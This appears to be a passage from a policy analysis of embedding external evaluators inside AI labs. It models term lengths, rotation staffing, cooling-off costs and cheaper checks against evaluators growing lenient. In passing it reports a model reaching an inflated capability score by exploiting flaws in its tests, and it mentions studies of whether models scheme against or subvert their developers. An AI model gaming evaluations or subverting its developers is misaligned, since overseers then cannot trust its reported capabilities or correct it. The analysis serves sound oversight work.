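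Suppose that *L* is 2 months and *D* is 36. The evaluator's usefulness peaks at 0.80 just before the end of his sixth month and then declines. As with the company auditor, the best stay is the one with the highest average usefulness, not the one that ends at the peak. Here it lasts about 13 months and averages 0.69. Stays of 3 months and of 60 months both average about 0.46, because the evaluator spends most of the shorter stay still learning and most of the longer one becoming less critical of the lab.

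A rule of thumb explains why the best stay is about a year. Each new evaluator wastes roughly *L* months in learning, which is a share *L*/*T* of a stay of *T* months. Drift costs him on average about *T*/2*D*. The sum of the two losses is smallest when

*T* = √(2*LD*)

This gives 12 months for the example, close to the exact answer. Because of the square root, a large mistake about drift leads to a smaller mistake about the term. If evaluators drift four times more slowly than their employer believes, the best term is only twice as long as the one the employer calculates.

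The table shows the exact results for two learning times and two drift times, in months, with the average usefulness of three different stays.

| *L* | *D* | Best stay | Average at the best stay | Average over 4 months | Average over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 13 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 120 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 36 | 23 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 120 | 41 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

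An evaluator who stays four months, as Apollo's team will, is hardly affected by drift. His average is about 0.55 if he learns quickly and about 0.25 if he learns slowly, whichever drift time is right. A stay that short gives almost no extra protection from clientitis and may waste most of the access. A two-year term comes within 0.05 of the best average in all four cases, so it is a sensible choice for an organisation that doesn't know how fast its evaluators learn or drift.

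There is little evidence on how long reviewers need to learn how a lab works. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five working days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release and that it got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Learning how a company trains, monitors and uses its models must take longer than testing one model from outside. Transluce's six weeks are about 30 working days, only 50% more than the standard's figure for the simpler job.

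Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for longer stays. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who stays for less time than it takes to develop a model will see only part of the process.

*L* and *D* also depend on the terms of access, and probably move together. METR's team at Anthropic can talk to employees as colleagues do, so it should learn quickly and make friends quickly. That is closest to the first row of the table, which gives a term of about a year. Apollo's team has a list of approved contacts, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. They will learn slowly, and perhaps drift slowly too, since they have fewer people to grow fond of.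 By this reasoning, Apollo's team should stay about three times as long as METR's. But OpenAI has given the shortest terms to the evaluators with the most limited access.

However, an evaluator who hears only from people the host has chosen may adopt the host's outlook faster than one who can also hear from the host's internal critics.

The formula also assumes that evaluators arrive with no bias towards the lab. METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. If such ties mean that evaluators start with a tenth less independence, every figure in the table falls by a tenth and the best length of stay doesn't change. Rotation doesn't reduce this bias, because each replacement arrives with it too.

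Good handovers are the easiest improvement. If a predecessor's notes and a few weeks of overlap cut the learning time from two months to one, the best length of stay falls from 13 months to 9 and the average rises from 0.69 to 0.78. With six seats and two-year terms, one evaluator could leave every four months, and each newcomer would have five colleagues to learn from. But newcomers would also pick up their colleagues' habits, as new examiners at the New York Fed seem to have done.

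Evaluators may have trouble passing their notes to successors. METR's team uses laptops issued by Anthropic, and OpenAI is providing devices for Transluce's staff. If an evaluator's working papers stay on the lab's machines, a successor can read them only while the lab allows it.

### How many evaluators rotation needs

METR and Apollo have each put six people into a lab. If four labs each had six seats, the evaluators would need 24 people, as long as each could move straight from one lab to the next. The labs are unlikely to accept that, because they fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Someone who left Anthropic on Friday and joined OpenAI as an evaluator on Monday would technically comply with the proposed ban on working at two labs at once, but would still know the secrets Anthropic wants to protect.

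Rotation between labs therefore probably requires a gap, and the gap requires more people:

people needed = seats × (term + gap) ÷ term

| Term | No gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 | 60 | 96 |
| 1 year | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| 2 years | 24 | 30 | 36 |

A long gap after a short term is very expensive, because most of the staff are waiting out the gap at any given time. A two-year term with a one-year gap needs the same number of people as a one-year term with a six-month gap.

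Twenty-four seats may also be too few. Six companies signed the White House accord, and six seats at each would make 36, without allowing for any gaps. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people can't audit a frontier lab and would use most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. He noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. The two METR researchers and their colleague from Redwood who investigated the Hugging Face incident also had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

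Evaluation organisations can't hire this many people soon. Apollo Research (2024) reported hiring five full-time staff in six months. At that rate, one organisation would need more than 14 months to find the 12 extra people for a six-month gap after one-year terms, and nearly two and a half years to find 24. Several organisations can recruit at once, but they would compete with each other and with the labs for the same candidates. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research said it planned more hiring rounds for the second half of the year, though for policy and national security staff as well as researchers.

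Evaluators could reduce the conflict over secrets by rotating away from the labs instead of between them. Someone might review Anthropic for two years, work on METR's public research for a year, and then return to Anthropic. He would carry no secrets to a rival lab, and a colleague would have checked his work in the meantime. American audit partners return to clients this way, and the results for medical-device plants give the idea some support. This arrangement would need the same 36 people, but the 12 away from the labs could test released models or write up methods, so their employers would get useful work for their pay.

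Rotation has another drawback when the host approves each evaluator. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are all reasonable grounds. But a company that wanted a gentler reviewer could use the same power to refuse a strict one, and every change of staff gives it another opportunity. With 24 seats, labs would approve 24 people a year if terms lasted one year, 72 if they lasted four months, and 12 if they lasted two years.

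Longer relationships also suit the labs. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Apollo has already published joint work with OpenAI on training meant to prevent scheming, and one of its questions in the new pilot is whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) discloses the earlier projects. Replacing all six evaluators would still leave Apollo assessing something close to work it helped with. Avoiding that would require a different organisation, which would bring the first-year costs that companies face when they change audit firms.

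Switching to a new reviewing organisation would be harder for a lab than for a listed company. The head of Fathom, a non-profit that has promoted laws on independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most of them have never worked inside a lab. METR was assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI by November, so a rule limiting each organisation to one lab would have left one of the two companies without its most experienced reviewer.

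### How quickly knowledge of a lab goes out of date

Knowledge of an AI lab probably stays useful for only months, whereas bank examiners can still use much of what they learned five years ago. METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk claims all fell within about 13 months, and each covered newer models than the one before. An evaluator who left after the first review and returned for the third would have missed the second and the models it covered.

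Evaluation methods change as well as models. Early evaluators asked a model a question and judged its answer. By 2026 evaluators were testing models that work through long tasks with tools, and the software around the model could change the result considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's test of GPT-5.4, which measured how long a task the model could complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. The first result was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the figure was about 6 hours. An evaluator who returned to the work without knowing about this kind of cheating could have reported the higher figure.

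Some knowledge may stay true through several models, such as which logs are incomplete, who can explain an odd result and how managers respond to bad news.

How fast an evaluator's knowledge of a lab goes out of date affects both remedies. Suppose half of it becomes outdated every six months. His secrets are then worth half as much to a rival after a six-month gap and a quarter as much after a year, which is why the lab wants a gap. But he has also lost the same share of the knowledge that made him a good reviewer, so his organisation pays for the gap and then for retraining him.

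A resident also has to keep relearning the lab, so staying longer doesn't solve the problem. If knowledge in the formula halves every six months, with *L* at 2 and *D* at 36, the best stay falls only from 13 months to 12, but the average falls from 0.69 to 0.59. A term limit therefore wastes less in a field that changes quickly, because some of what the departing evaluator knew would soon have been useless anyway.

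Labs could start building new models less often. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has put off its next big pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January 2027. If the pace does slow, labs' secrets will keep their value for longer and labs will want longer gaps, but evaluators who wait out a gap will have less to catch up on.

### What a cooling-off period would cost

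A gap between work at different labs protects secrets, while a cooling-off period before an evaluator may take a job with the lab he reviews is meant to protect his judgement. The evaluator bears most of the burden of the cooling-off period. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover both conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

The cost of temporarily barring evaluators from joining labs depends on the pay gap between evaluators and labs, and on which employers the bar covers. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator earns $300,000 a year, his host lab would pay him $700,000 in salary and shares, and a rival lab would pay $650,000. A one-year bar on joining the host costs him only $50,000, because he can go to the rival instead. If the bar covers every lab, he stays in his old job for the year and loses $400,000.

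An evaluation organisation that wanted to make up the difference over a two-year term would have to pay the evaluator $25,000 more a year for a bar on the host alone, or $200,000 more for a bar on all labs. It couldn't easily limit the raise to people who plan to leave, since everybody would say they did. For 24 evaluators, the raises would total $0.6 million a year in the first case and $4.8 million in the second.

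A lab that fears leaks has good reason to want the wider bar, because an evaluator who takes a job at a rival brings the same secrets as one who goes there to evaluate it. But the wider bar costs eight times as much in this example, and it weakens an evaluator's incentive to impress rival labs by finding faults at his host lab.

Shares make it harder to predict how much a bar on joining a lab would cost an evaluator. In November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone who joins a lab shortly before such a sale may receive shares that soon become much more valuable. A bar covering those months could cost an evaluator several years' pay, while the same bar a year later would cost only the difference in salaries. A good candidate who expects a sale might join the lab right away instead of becoming an evaluator.

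Non-profits would struggle to pay for this. In 2024 Apollo Research was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders spent a lot of time on fundraising. Anthropic and Accenture, by contrast, together plan to spend at least $400 million a year on AI safety, and $4.8 million would be little more than 1 per cent of that. But a lab that paid its own evaluators bonuses for staying independent would be exerting the kind of influence that the bar should prevent. The labs could instead pay into a common fund that somebody else controls, like the central pool that paid factories' auditors in the Gujarat experiment.

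A bar in the other direction would keep former lab employees from reviewing the lab they left. It would cost little in pay, but evaluators need people who understand how labs work. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that experts will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. An organisation with seats at several labs could send a recruit from Anthropic to OpenAI for his first year, but this would place someone with recent inside knowledge of Anthropic at its main competitor.

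### Cheaper ways to keep experienced evaluators honest

Having a newcomer judge a sample of each reviewer's decisions would take about a tenth of a working year per reviewer. For 24 seats, that means two to three extra people, compared with 12 for a six-month gap after each one-year term. It would also provide evidence of clientitis, whereas people who adopt rotation only assume that it is present.

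A new reviewer must see the evidence the resident reviewer saw, so the lab has to let in another outsider. Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's November report concerned publication, and they apply much less to one more person who signs the same agreement and reads the evidence in the same office. OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, but the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation and may not have the time or skill to repeat the tests.

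Two organisations could also assess the same thing at the same lab, which would let readers compare their reports. Doing this for every seat would take another 24 people. It would take fewer to duplicate only the questions where a mild answer would do the most harm, such as whether a model has ever tried to subvert its developers while the company was using it.

None of this affects financial ties. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would earn the same whichever Faculty employees worked in the lab, and Accenture would want to keep the group after they had all left. Ending one of the two contracts would remedy this, at the expense of Accenture and Anthropic. A cheaper alternative is to have other people decide what Faculty is paid and whether it is hired again. At an assumed $300,000 each, salaries for all 24 evaluators would total $7.2 million a year, a small sum compared with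 the labs' budgets but a large one compared with the donations that support the evaluators now.

The table brings the costs together, using the assumed figures above: 24 seats, and pay of $300,000 for evaluators.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year term limit | Friendship with the host's staff; defence of one's own past decisions | Up to 0.05 of average usefulness, compared with the best term | Everyone who relies on the reports |
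| Rotation between labs, with a 6-month gap after each year | The same | 12 more evaluators; repeated learning; more approvals by the host | Evaluation organisations and their donors; labs, through the risk to secrets |
| Two years at a lab, a year away, then a return | The same, for as long as the evaluator is away | 12 more evaluators, who can do public research while they are away | Evaluation organisations and their donors |
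| One-year bar on joining the host | Hope of a job there | $50,000 for each evaluator who would have moved | The evaluator, or his employer through higher pay |
| One-year bar on joining any lab | Hope of a job at any lab; leaks to rivals | $400,000 for each evaluator who would have moved, and a weaker reason to be strict | The same |
| Bar on reviewing a former employer | Old loyalties; judging one's own work | Fewer candidates with inside knowledge | Evaluation organisations |
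| Change of the whole organisation | The organisation's past judgements and its wish to be invited back | Learning from the start, with few qualified successors | The lab and the new organisation |
| Newcomer's check on a sample of decisions | Any lean that one evaluator has and the newcomer doesn't share | 2 to 3 more evaluators, and access for them | Evaluation organisations; the lab grants the access |
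| Common fund that pays evaluators | Dependence on the host's money | About $7 million a year in salaries | Donors, or all the labs together |
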